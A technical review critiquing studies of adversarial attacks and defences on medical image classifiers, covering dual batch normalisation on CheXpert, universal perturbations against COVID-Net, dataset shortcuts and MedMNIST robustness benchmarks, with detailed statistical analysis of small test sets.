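Plain adversarial training significantly lowered the AUC for clean knee and lung images. It lowered the AUC less for clean CheXpert radiographs, which Han and colleagues attribute to the much larger training set. This fits the theory that robustness needs more data, but the three collections also differ in image type and task difficulty.

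The published article adds a cleaner experiment, which trained models on random subsets of 1,910 and 19,103 CheXpert radiographs. With dual batch normalisation, the AUC for most findings rose as the training set grew. But plain adversarial training on the full set gave about the same AUC as training on a tenth of it for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and a collapsed lung. All the comparisons used the same 202 test images, so the trend for collapsed lungs depends on very few patients.

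### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

A ResNet contains many batch normalisation layers, which keep the values passing through the network on a steady scale. During training, each layer takes a feature x, subtracts its mean μ over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation σ, and rescales the result:

γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

The network learns γ and β like its other parameters. It also keeps running averages of μ and σ, which replace the batch values after training.

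Dual batch normalisation gives the network two sets of these layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images. Everything else is shared. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 64 clean images.
2. Attack each of them with ten steps of PGD, using a budget of 0.005 (about 1.3 grey levels).
3. Run the clean images through the network with the first set of normalisation layers, and compute the loss.
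4. Run the attacked images through it with the second set, and compute their loss.
5. Adjust the shared parameters to lower the sum of the two losses. Each set of normalisation layers learns only from its own images.

According to Han and colleagues, plain adversarial training smooths the loss so much that the network misses details that distinguish the classes. With separate layers for clean and adversarial images, the network can keep those details for clean images and still learn to resist attacks.

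After training, the network can use only one set of layers to classify a new radiograph, and nobody knows whether an attacker has altered the image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, measured the loss in accuracy from using each set on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Normalisation layers in use | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
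|---|---|---|---|
| Set for clean images | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Set for attacked images | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| One shared set for both | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |

With the clean layers, the network was accurate but had practically no robustness. With the other set, it was robust but lost 12 points of clean accuracy. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 are easily enough to establish differences of this size. (The last row also shows why AutoAttack matters: under PGD alone, the shared layers look almost as robust as the separate ones.)

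Han and colleagues attribute the preserved accuracy to the clean layers and the robustness to the other layers. If their networks behave like those of Zhang and colleagues, a hospital cannot have both at once, and the network with equal accuracy has little protection against attack. This trade-off may be smaller on radiographs, because Han and colleagues trained with a perturbation budget about a sixth of that used by Zhang and colleagues.

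Zhang and colleagues also asked which part of the normalisation layers has to be separate. Separate γ and β with shared statistics gave 44.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly as high as with two complete sets. They concluded that the common explanation, that clean and attacked images have very different statistics, is mostly wrong.

The method has done less well in other medical tests. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* reports that on kidney cancer slides it protected a network no better than plain adversarial training, which had lowered the clean AUC only from 0.960 to 0.954. In a comparison covered by AuntMinnie's *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks*, a closely related scheme called domain-specific batch normalisation had a clean AUC of 0.541, compared with 0.692 for ordinary training and 0.657 for routine adversarial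 training.

### Seven radiographs with a collapsed lung

The preprint lists an AUC for each of the seven findings but not how many test radiographs show each one, though this can be worked out from the sensitivities and specificities. For pneumothorax, the sensitivity after ordinary training was 0.714, which is 5 out of 7. The specificities of 0.795 and 0.995 are 155 and 194 out of 195, and 7 plus 195 makes 202. *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021) lists eight pneumothorax images in the full validation set of 234 images, which includes side views. With eight or fewer positives, only 5 out of 7 gives 0.714.

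The same method gives the other counts in the table. The last column is the 95% margin of error for the AUC after ordinary training.

| Finding | Radiographs showing it | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, adversarial training with dual normalisation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 75 | 0.808 | 0.818 | ±0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 66 | 0.798 | 0.853 | ±0.07 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 64 | 0.912 | 0.931 | ±0.05 |
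| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 42 | 0.937 | 0.927 | ±0.05 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) | 32 | 0.918 | 0.936 | ±0.07 |
| Pneumonia | 8 | 0.857 | 0.794 | ±0.17 |
| Pneumothorax | 7 | 0.865 | 0.791 | ±0.17 |

Adversarial training did better on four findings and worse on three, and the average AUC over all seven fell by only 0.006. The two large losses, 0.063 and 0.074, are on the two findings with the fewest cases, so they could easily be due to chance, though they could also be real.

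The AUC here is the mean of seven shares, one for each pneumothorax radiograph. Each share is the fraction of the 195 other radiographs that the network scores lower than that one. A gap of 0.074 in the mean is a gap of 7 × 0.074, or about 0.52, in the sum of the shares, so moving a single patient's radiograph from the top of the ranking to the middle would produce the whole difference.

The margins come from a standard formula by Hanley and McNeil. For an AUC of A, measured on n₁ diseased and n₀ healthy images, the squared standard error is

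SE² = [ A(1−A) + (n₁−1)(Q₁−A²) + (n₀−1)(Q₂−A²) ] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A/(2−A) estimates the probability that two random diseased images both score higher than one healthy image. Q₂ = 2A²/(1+A) estimates the probability that one diseased image scores higher than two healthy ones. Both estimates depend on an assumed shape for the score distribution, so the results are approximate, especially with only seven cases.

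For pneumothorax, the formula gives a standard error of 0.089 and a margin of ±0.174. A hundred times as many healthy radiographs would only reduce the margin to ±0.172, because the average would still depend on the same seven diseased radiographs. Seven more diseased ones would reduce it to ±0.12. The precision of an AUC therefore depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, which in medicine is usually the patients with the disease.

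Sensitivity is even less certain. The exact 95% interval for 5 out of 7 is 29% to 96%. After adversarial training, the network found 4 of the 7, so the sensitivities of 71% and 57% differ by one patient.

Specificity differed greatly between the two networks. On the 195 radiographs without disease, the ordinary network raised 40 false alarms and the adversarially trained one raised 1. If the thresholds had been fixed in advance, this difference would be highly significant by McNemar's test. But Han and colleagues chose each threshold to bring sensitivity and specificity jointly closest to 100%, apparently using the test images themselves. With only seven diseased radiographs, a change in the rank of one can shift the threshold sharply, so the difference in false alarms may be largely due to the difference in thresholds.

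### Intervals that are too narrow

The preprint's confidence intervals suggest much greater precision. For cardiomegaly after ordinary training, Han and colleagues give an AUC of 0.798 with a 95% interval of 0.782 to 0.814, or ±0.016. The Hanley–McNeil formula with 66 diseased and 136 healthy radiographs gives ±0.07, more than four times as wide. *CheXpert* supports the wider interval, with cardiomegaly AUCs between 0.828 and 0.854 and intervals of about ±0.06 for the networks it tested on the same 200 validation studies.

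The preprint's intervals are also inconsistent with its p-values. After adversarial training with dual normalisation, the 95% interval for cardiomegaly is 0.841 to 0.866, entirely above the first interval. Such a gap would normally indicate a clear difference, but the preprint reports a p-value of 0.177.

A likely explanation is that Han and colleagues computed the intervals by bootstrapping, drawing many new samples at random from the test images and recording how much the result varies. Each sample should be as large as the test set. The printed widths for sensitivity and specificity match one standard deviation in samples of 1,000 images, when they should match 1.96 standard deviations in samples of 202. Either error alone would make an interval about half as wide as it should be.

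This criticism applies only to the preprint. The published article leaves its intervals to a supplement, where Han and colleagues may have corrected them.

### From "no significant difference" to equivalence

To test each difference, Han and colleagues randomly exchanged the two networks' predictions 1,000 times and counted how often the exchanged versions differed by more than the real ones. For the pneumothorax AUC this gave p = 0.33, so interchangeable networks would show such a gap about a third of the time. (The p-values are evidently one-sided, since none is above 0.5, even where two scores agree to three decimals.)

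That result is compatible with the two networks being equally accurate or very different. If the correlation between the two AUCs, which come from the same radiographs, is 0.5, the 95% interval for the change in AUC runs from −0.26 to +0.12. The adversarially trained network could be somewhat better at finding a collapsed lung, or so much worse that it shouldn't be used.

Han and colleagues called a difference significant only if p was below 0.001. Such a strict threshold reduces the risk of falsely claiming a difference but raises the risk of falsely claiming there is none. With 1,000 exchanges, p can only be a multiple of 0.001, so a difference was significant only if no exchange produced one as large. For pneumothorax, that would have required an AUC gap of about 0.30. The AUC could have dropped from 0.865 to 0.60, not far from guessing, and the result would still have been "no significant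 difference".

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the networks differ by an amount that matters, and requires the data to reject it:

1. Before seeing the results, the researchers state a margin Δ, the largest difference in AUC that they would accept as unimportant.
2. They test whether the data rule out that the new network is worse by Δ or more.
3. They test whether the data rule out that it is better by Δ or more.
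4. They claim equivalence only if both tests succeed, each at the 5% level.

This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. A developer who only wants to know whether adversarial training reduces accuracy can omit the third step, since an improvement would be welcome, and run what is called a non-inferiority test.

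The choice of the margin Δ is a medical judgement. Assuming a correlation of 0.5, the 90% interval for cardiomegaly runs from about 0.00 to 0.11. With Δ = 0.05, the adversarially trained network passes as non-inferior but not as equivalent, because it might be better by more than the margin. It also passes as non-inferior for effusion, consolidation and atelectasis. It just fails for oedema, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.04, and fails by much more for pneumonia and pneumothorax, with lower limits of −0.21 and −0.23.

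These results are illustrative because nobody set the margin in advance, and they depend on the assumed correlation. If that correlation were zero, only cardiomegaly and effusion would pass. Han and colleagues released their code and trained networks, so others could calculate the real correlation from the individual scores.

For pneumothorax, no outcome on this test set could have shown equivalence at that margin. The 90% interval extends about 0.16 in each direction, so it would not fit between −0.05 and +0.05 even if the two measured AUCs were identical. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the networks are equal, a study needs a standard error no larger than Δ/2.93. The table gives the sample sizes needed to reach this for an AUC of about 0.83, again with a correlation of 0.5.

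| Margin Δ | Radiographs with pneumothorax | Radiographs in all, if 7 in 202 show it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 56 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 220 | 6,400 |
| 0.02 | 1,390 | 40,200 |

Deliberately collecting extra pneumothorax cases would considerably reduce the total, because most of the healthy radiographs in the last column add little precision.

The pathology study makes the same inference from a high p-value. On clean slides, the AUC was 0.946 with dual normalisation and 0.960 with ordinary training, and the study calls dual normalisation "not significantly inferior" because p was 0.58. Supporting that claim would have required a non-inferiority test with a stated margin.

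### Several slices from one knee

The evidence that dual normalisation also removes the cost on small collections comes from the knee and lung images, which have a different weakness. The 3,081 knee slices come from 917 scans, between three and four per scan, and neighbouring slices show nearly the same ligament. A network that misreads one of them will probably misread the next. If each scan contributes m slices whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then n slices carry about as much information as

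n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 3.36 and ρ = 0.8, the 3,081 slices are worth about 1,070. If the slices of a scan always stood or fell together, they would be worth 917.

This effect matters little for the test set itself. Han and colleagues describe dividing the slices at random, which spreads slices from the same scan across the subsets, so the roughly 308 test slices would come from about 270 different scans.

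The scattering does more harm by putting slices of the same knee in both the training and test sets. When a scan has three slices and one of them is in the test set, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the others is in the training set. The network can then do well by recognising knees from the training set. The problem is worse for the lung patches, with between seven and eight per scan. This overlap probably raises the scores of all the networks, but may not do so equally, so the direction of the error in the comparison is unknown. Dividing the images by patient avoids the overlap, as in CheXpert, where Garbin and colleagues confirm that each patient appears in only one of the sets.

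The reader study also has repeated measurements, though they matter less there. Six radiologists rated saliency maps for 100 images of each kind on how well each map pointed to the disease, from 0 (useless) to 5.

| Images | Ordinary training | Plain adversarial training | With dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

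Pooling the ratings gives 600 per kind of image and, for the radiographs, a p-value of 10⁻¹⁶⁰, but the six ratings of each image are not independent. The differences between the networks are large enough to remain significant when each radiologist's ratings are taken alone. The three networks also rank in the same order each time, except that one radiologist preferred the ordinary maps of the knee to those from plain adversarial training. Han and colleagues leave open whether better maps lead to better diagnoses.

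### The 22,433 external radiographs

The test on NIH radiographs largely solves the shortage of diseased cases. The NIH collection has 5,302 images labelled as pneumothorax, so a random fifth should contain about 1,060. At an AUC of 0.80, the margin of error would be about ±0.016, or somewhat more because many patients contributed several images. Han and colleagues divided the collection by patient, and none of its images were in the training set.

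In the published article, Han and colleagues write that in this more precise comparison the network with dual normalisation performed comparably overall but generalised "slightly worse" than the ordinary one for findings such as cardiomegaly, oedema and atelectasis. On the 202 CheXpert radiographs, it had outperformed the ordinary network on cardiomegaly and atelectasis. They suggest that the results changed because pixel intensities differ between the two collections and because robust training needs more data to generalise.

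If the first reason is right, the external test doesn't measure whether the two networks are equally accurate at the hospital that supplied the training images, because they could be equal there and differ elsewhere. The NIH labels, which come from software, are also less reliable than the radiologists' labels on the 202 radiographs. The external images provide no evidence about the small knee and lung collections, or about how well the clean normalisation layers resist an attack.

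Han and colleagues stated no equivalence margin, but the external set was probably large enough to test one of 0.05, or perhaps 0.03 for pneumothorax. To test accuracy at the original hospital, they could have held back some of the CheXpert training images. *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classification* (2021) describes the official validation set as very small, attributes the high variance of results partly to its size, and tests on 33,745 held-back images instead. About 8.7% of the training images are labelled as pneumothorax, so a test set of that size would contain nearly 3,000 cases. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* does the same with 29,318 images, divided by patient.

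The drawback is again that a program extracted the labels from reports. CheXpert's 500 expert-labelled test studies were not yet public, and they would have added only about 17 patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) if it is as common there as in the 202. The small set has stayed in use, and a 2024 study of saliency methods also tested on the 202 frontal images, according to the Radiological Society of North America's page *CheXpert chest radiograph dataset*.

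## COVID-19 chest X-ray classifiers attacked with one shared perturbation

In the experiments described so far, the attacker computed a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that, when added to images, changes a classifier's answer on most of them. In 2020, researchers in Japan tested universal perturbations on COVID-Net, an open-source network that classifies chest X-rays as normal, COVID-19 or other pneumonia. Their test set had 31 COVID-19 images.

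### One pattern for every image

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a pattern v that stays within the budget ε at every pixel and satisfies

P( C(x + v) ≠ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

C(x) is the label that the classifier gives image x, P is the probability over randomly drawn images, and δ is the share of images that may resist. They build the pattern up from a set of images:

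1. Start with an empty pattern, v = 0.
2. Take an image x from the set. If x + v still has the same label as x, compute a small extra change that alters the label and add it to v.
3. Pull back any pixel of v that exceeds the budget.
4. Go through the set repeatedly until v changes the label of a chosen share of its images.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet photographs to compute one pattern for each of six networks, changing no pixel value by more than 10 grey levels. The patterns changed 78% to 94% of the networks' labels on 50,000 other photographs. For one network, a pattern computed from only 500 photographs changed more than 30% of the labels, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The networks assigned most of the altered photographs to a few "dominant" labels.

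### Attacking COVID-Net

Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, attacked two versions of COVID-Net, Small and Large. The images came from COVIDx, which COVID-Net's developers had compiled from several public sources.

| | Normal | Other pneumonia | COVID-19 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,966 | 5,451 | 152 | 13,569 |
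| Test images | 100 | 100 | 31 | 231 |

The patterns were computed from the training images, using FGSM for the extra change in step 2. The budget was 1% or 2% of the average image's largest pixel value, or about 2.4 and 4.7 grey levels. An untargeted pattern only has to change the label, while a targeted one has to produce a particular label. The table gives success rates on the test images.

| Aim of the pattern | Small, 1% | Small, 2% | Large, 1% | Large, 2% |
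|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change of label | 64.9% | 87.4% | 77.1% | 85.7% |
| "Normal" | 64.9% | 96.1% | 56.7% | 93.9% |
| "Pneumonia" | 61.9% | 98.3% | 53.2% | 98.3% |
| "COVID-19" | 84.0% | 100% | 92.2% | 100% |

The targeted rates include images that already had the target label. Small classified 46% of the images as normal with a random pattern of the 1% size, so the 64.9% rate overstates the attack's effect.

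The untargeted rate must count images whose predicted label changed, although Hirano and colleagues define it as the share of images that do not get their true label. The Small model misclassified 7.4% of the images with no pattern added, yet the rate for one random pattern was only 0.4%.

At the 2% budget, the untargeted patterns made both networks label almost every normal and pneumonia image as COVID-19. Small's label changed on 202 of 231 images (87.4%). The other 29 are about as many as it labelled COVID-19 under a weak random pattern, so the attack probably made it label every image COVID-19, and those 29 already had that label. If so, robust accuracy was 13.4%, because only the 31 COVID-19 images were labelled correctly. The same pattern would have left a robust accuracy of 50% on a test set in which half the images were COVID-19.

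Hirano and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 became the dominant label because it was rare. A shared perturbation changes the most labels when it pushes every image into the smallest class. The developers had also given COVID-19 images extra weight in training, which may have made that label easier to trigger.

### What 31 images can show

The most harmful attack for patients is one that hides COVID-19. At the 1% budget, patterns aimed at "normal" or "pneumonia" mostly failed on Small's COVID-19 images, but at 2% they succeeded on almost all of them. As with the pneumothorax cases in CheXpert, the precision of these results depends on the number of positive images, which is 31 here.

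With a budget of 2%, the perturbation meant to make Small classify images as "normal" failed on nine of the 231 images. Between zero and nine of these could be COVID-19 images, although the phrase "almost all" suggests few are. The table gives Wilson intervals for several possible counts.

| COVID-19 images called normal | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 31 of 31 | 100% | 89.0% to 100% |
| 28 of 31 | 90.3% | 75.1% to 96.7% |
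| 22 of 31 | 71.0% | 53.4% to 83.9% |

For all 231 images, the interval around 96.1% is much narrower, from 92.8% to 97.9%. Even the result in the lowest row is enough to conclude that the attack hides many COVID-19 cases. But 31 images are too few to tell whether one version of COVID-Net resists the attack somewhat better than another. Estimating a rate of 90% to within ±5 points takes about 140 COVID-19 images.

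### Skin, retinal and pneumonia classifiers

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, repeated the attack with much larger test sets and seven network designs. The chest images came from the paediatric pneumonia set, newly divided into 1,800 for training and 540 for testing, with equal numbers from each class. The table gives the results for Inception V3. Here the budget limits the pattern's overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes) to a percentage of the average image's size.

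| Images | Classes | Test images | Untargeted (budget) | Targeted (budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 7 | 3,015 | 92.2% (4%) | 94.4%, "melanoma" (2%) |
| Retinal OCT | 4 | 3,360 | 70.2% (6%) | 95.9%, "neovascularisation" (6%) |
| Chest radiographs | 2 | 540 | 81.7% (4%) | 93.3%, "pneumonia" (2%) |

On the chest radiographs, untargeted attacks had success rates of only about 50% against two other networks, VGG16 and VGG19. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto call these networks relatively robust, but with two equal classes, a perturbation that gives every image the same label changes about half of the labels. Under attack, VGG16 classified most of the images as pneumonia and VGG19 classified most of them as normal, so both were about as accurate as random guessing.

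Perturbations computed on Inception V3 changed about 45% of the labels that other architectures gave to skin images, but only 10% for chest radiographs and 2% for retinal scans. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto concluded that the perturbations are specific to an architecture, and suspected that they might transfer better with colour images and more classes.

Later work on coloured tissue slides fits that suspicion. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked large networks trained on pathology slides and then adapted to many tasks. They computed a pattern on one network, UNI2-h, while hiding random parts of the image and of the network's internal connections so that the pattern would not depend on that network's details. The pattern reduced UNI2-h's accuracy on nine tissue types to 12%, about the level of guessing. It also reduced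 Virchow2's accuracy from 97% to 26% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96% to 49%, although neither was used to compute the pattern.

The attacker may not need medical images. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, computed patterns from everyday photographs, with full access to the medical networks. The patterns changed the labels on about 80% of skin images and about 50% of chest radiographs, the latter again because the network classified nearly everything as normal.

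### A sample of one pattern

Testing one pattern on n images estimates how often that pattern succeeds. More test images make the estimate more precise, but they don't show how well a pattern computed the same way from other images would have done.

When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the order of their photographs, the algorithm produced nearly uncorrelated patterns. Minagi and colleagues found that patterns from ImageNet changed about 60% of a retinal classifier's labels, while patterns from another collection of photographs changed about 40%. The choice of test images cannot explain this gap, because with 3,360 test images each rate has a margin of error of only about ±1.7 points.

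The 2021 study has a similarly puzzling result on retinal scans, where DenseNet-169 had a rate of 50.3%, compared with 69% to 73% for the other six networks. When the budget limited the change to each pixel instead of the overall size, its rate was 72.3%, similar to the others. With only one pattern per network, it is unclear whether DenseNet-169 resists patterns limited by overall size or the algorithm happened to produce a weak one.

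Suppose the true success rate varies from pattern to pattern with a standard deviation of τ, and researchers test k patterns on the same n images. The standard error of the average rate p is then at most about

√( τ²/k + p(1−p)/n )

For p = 70% and an invented τ of 8 points, the margins of error are:

| Patterns | Test images | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | ±16.8 points |
| 1 | 2,310 | ±15.8 points |
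| 10 | 231 | ±7.7 points |

Using ten patterns halves the margin of error, whereas using ten times as many images barely reduces it. To estimate τ, researchers can draw several separate subsets of the training images, compute a pattern from each and test them all. Ten patterns determine τ only to within a factor of about two. An attacker can compute several patterns and keep the strongest, so a security test should report the result for the strongest pattern as well as the average. The strongest pattern should be chosen using images outside the test set.

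At the 1% budget, the pattern against COVID-Net Large changed 28 more labels than the one against Small, which is more than sampling error on 231 images would explain. Large also did worse when the budget limited the overall size of the pattern. With only two patterns per network, this is weak evidence that Large is more vulnerable.

### Retraining and denoising

To defend COVID-Net Small, Hirano and colleagues computed ten patterns against it, added a randomly chosen one to half of the training images, and trained the network for five more passes over the data. They then computed a new pattern against the retrained network, and repeated the procedure five times.

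At the 2% budget, the untargeted rate fell from 87.4% to 22.1%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 90%. The 95% interval for the new rate is 17% to 28%, so the improvement is far larger than sampling error, at least for the one pattern tested at the end. The network still misclassified 45 of the 100 pneumonia images.

For patterns aimed at "COVID-19" with a 1% budget, the rate fell from 84.0% to 16.5% (38 images). Fifteen of these were pneumonia images, so the network recognised at most 23 of the 31 real COVID-19 cases. This does not fit the study's statement that the network classified the COVID-19 images almost correctly. Retraining may have made the network less likely to label any image "COVID-19".

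The same retraining procedure had mixed results in the 2021 study. The success rate of untargeted patterns fell from 70.2% to 13.1% on retinal scans but only from 92.2% to 82.1% on skin images, where the dominant label changed from round to round. On chest radiographs it fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, but the retrained network classified most of the images as normal, so it was hardly more useful than before. Retraining worked better against targeted patterns. On retinal and chest images, it reduced their success rate to the share of images that would have had the target label anyway.

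Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, tried to clean the images instead, though they were defending against ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks rather than universal ones. Their denoising network estimates the attacker's changes and removes them. They trained it so that a classifier's scores for the cleaned image would match its scores for the original. The classifier was a VGG19 network trained on images from a later version of COVIDx.

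| Classifier | Clean | Under FGSM | Under FGSM, with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, for which they trained the denoiser | 91% | 8% | 82% |
| COVID-Net, attacked by transfer | 87% | 64% | 33% |

On COVID-Net, the denoiser lowered performance more than the attack did. The F1 scores were 0.50 for normal images and 0.00 for the two diseases, the same as for a classifier that always predicts "normal" on three equal classes. The test collection had 100 COVID-19 images, and with 100 per class the margin around 82% would be about ±4 points, so chance does not explain either result. The recovery to 82% is weaker evidence of security, because Kansal and colleagues computed the attacks on VGG19 alone. Like the noise-based detector described earlier, the denoiser was never tested against an attacker who knew about it.

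### Sick and healthy patients from different sources

Another weakness of these COVID-19 results is that the classifiers may not have been detecting COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, developers often took radiographs of COVID-19 patients from one source and all other radiographs from another. Any systematic difference between the sources, such as the scanner or the lettering on the images, then predicted the label perfectly.

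DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a data set of this kind. They took 408 COVID-19 radiographs from a public collection of published figures and other online images, and the other radiographs from NIH ChestX-ray14. Networks trained on this data set did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their performance on radiographs from Spanish hospitals.

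Saliency maps highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This result comes from a single pair of images, so it shows that the networks could use the letters but not how often they did.

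Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed 61 studies of COVID-19 models and judged none of them potentially useful in the clinic. Sixteen used the paediatric pneumonia set for comparison, often without mentioning that its patients were all young children, so their models may have learned to tell children from adults. Some public collections contained copies of others, which put the same images in the training and test sets. Roberts and colleagues could count the test images in 32 diagnostic studies, and only six of those used more than 1,000.

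Zhang, Griner and colleagues later tested COVIDx directly in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023). They took normal radiographs from one hospital, altered the sharpness or contrast of a random half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. The networks were trained without COVID-19 labels, but they separated positive from negative COVIDx images with an AUC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast. On three collections assembled by medical institutions, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

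A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx reached an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other collections. A classifier trained on positive and negative patients from the same hospitals reached 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. The 2020 version of COVIDx that Hirano and colleagues used probably had the same fault, but this is not certain because Zhang, Griner and colleagues used a later, larger version.

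If a network relies on such a cue, its robust accuracy measures how reliably it identifies an image's source under attack. A network that relies on a bright letter could have high robust accuracy without detecting any disease, because changes of a few grey levels may not disturb the letter. If the cue is sharpness, a faint grainy pattern might imitate the other source and reduce robust accuracy to zero. The pattern that made COVID-Net classify every image as COVID-19 may have worked this way, though Hirano and colleagues did not test that. Adversarial training could even make a network rely more on the wrong cue, because it favours features that small changes cannot alter, and a bright letter is harder to alter than a faint shadow in the lung.

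Neither the COVID-Net study nor the denoiser study tested its networks on images from outside COVIDx. Testing on outside images would not be a complete safeguard, because DeGrave and colleagues found that some cues, such as the patient's position, carry over to other hospitals. A better test of robustness would use sick and healthy patients from the same hospitals over the same period. Zhang, Griner and colleagues used a test set of this kind, with 695 COVID-19 radiographs from 526 patients. If an attack made a classifier miss 90% of those radiographs, the margin of error on that rate would be ±2.2 percentage points, or slightly more because some patients have several images.

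## Small benchmark sets attacked in 2026, and variation between training runs

BreastMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST belong to MedMNIST, a collection of medical image sets that need no preparation. Yang and colleagues assembled 12 sets of two-dimensional images, totaling 708,069 images, and six sets of three-dimensional ones. They fixed the split into training, validation and test images so that researchers could compare methods on the same data. Later versions have images of up to 224 pixels a side, instead of the original 28.

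The 2D test sets range from 156 images in BreastMNIST to 47,280 in a set of kidney cell images. PneumoniaMNIST uses the 624 official test radiographs from Guangzhou. PathMNIST, a set of bowel tissue images, takes its 7,180 test images from a different clinical centre than its training images. The 8,829 test images of OrganSMNIST are slices from only 70 CT scans.

BreastMNIST has several peculiarities besides its small size. Its source dataset has three classes, normal, benign and malignant, and Yang and colleagues merged the first two because the small images made the full task too hard. They coded the merged class as "positive", so software will by default calculate sensitivity for the women without cancer. Angelakis (2026), in *Towards Democratising Low-Data Medical Image Classification*, found one image that occurs in both the training and test sets with conflicting labels. *Manifold Topological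 Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* excludes BreastMNIST because of reported inconsistencies in its source dataset.

Angelakis also reports that a small network found 56.19% of the malignant test images over five training runs, but only 48.10% with longer training, even though its overall score rose. These percentages equal 118 and 101 out of 210, which is five times 42, so the test set evidently contains 42 malignant images and 114 others.

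### Four compact networks trained on 50 images per class

In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, which appeared in April, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero trained four networks on seven MedMNIST sets, using only 50 training images per class. Each network had fewer than a million parameters. ZACH-ViT is a vision transformer that ignores where in the image each patch lies. Minimal-ViT is a conventional transformer, and ABMIL and TransMIL come from methods that classify a collection of patches as a whole.

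They trained every network five times, each with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial parameters and the order of the images. They then attacked each network with FGSM and with ten steps of PGD, at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, and averaged its scores over the budgets. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five runs.

| Network | PneumoniaMNIST, clean | PneumoniaMNIST, PGD | BreastMNIST, clean | BreastMNIST, PGD |
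|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.804 ± 0.019 | 0.309 ± 0.068 | 0.706 ± 0.071 | 0.082 ± 0.061 |
| TransMIL | 0.808 ± 0.014 | 0.242 ± 0.047 | 0.633 ± 0.016 | 0.079 ± 0.050 |
| ZACH-ViT | 0.813 ± 0.012 | 0.231 ± 0.011 | 0.642 ± 0.010 | 0.071 ± 0.031 |
| Minimal-ViT | 0.681 ± 0.031 | 0.141 ± 0.051 | 0.611 ± 0.015 | 0.071 ± 0.019 |

One caption in the study calls this measure AUC, while the text calls it "AUC@0.5". The second name means that the AUC formula was fed the network's final yes-or-no answers instead of its scores. With only two possible values, many pairs of images tie, and each tie counts half. If the network recognises a share s of the diseased images and a share c of the healthy ones, the result is

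s·c + ½ [ s(1−c) + (1−s)c ] = (s + c)/2

Angelakis notes in the November study that this is balanced accuracy, so ABMIL's 0.309 evidently means 30.9%. A program that always gave the same answer would score 50%, and all four networks scored below that under attack.

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero also ranked the networks on each set and averaged the ranks. Under PGD, ABMIL came first with an average of 2.00 and ZACH-ViT second with 2.29. That order depends on BreastMNIST, where ABMIL ranked first and ZACH-ViT third. If they had swapped places on that set, their average ranks would have swapped too. Their balanced accuracies there were only 1.1 points apart, and classifying one more malignant test image correctly raises balanced accuracy by 1.2 points.

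ABMIL's 7.8-point lead over ZACH-ViT on PneumoniaMNIST is within the margin of error. ABMIL's five runs varied so much that the margin is about ±8.4 points, even ignoring the choice of test images. (With so few runs, the standard error is multiplied by about 2.7 instead of 1.96.) ABMIL's 16.8-point lead over Minimal-ViT is larger than its margin of error, calculated the same way.

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero warn that they did not test small gaps for significance and that their attacks were short, standard ones. Using short attacks seems to have made little difference for ZACH-ViT. Their follow-up, *Curvature Under Attack in hZACH-ViT* (2026), also used 20-step PGD from three random starts with two loss functions. At a budget of 4/255, the success rates of the short and long attacks against ZACH-ViT were within about one point of each other on three MedMNIST sets, all between 96% and 100%.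 The follow-up did not include ABMIL, so a longer attack might still remove ABMIL's lead.

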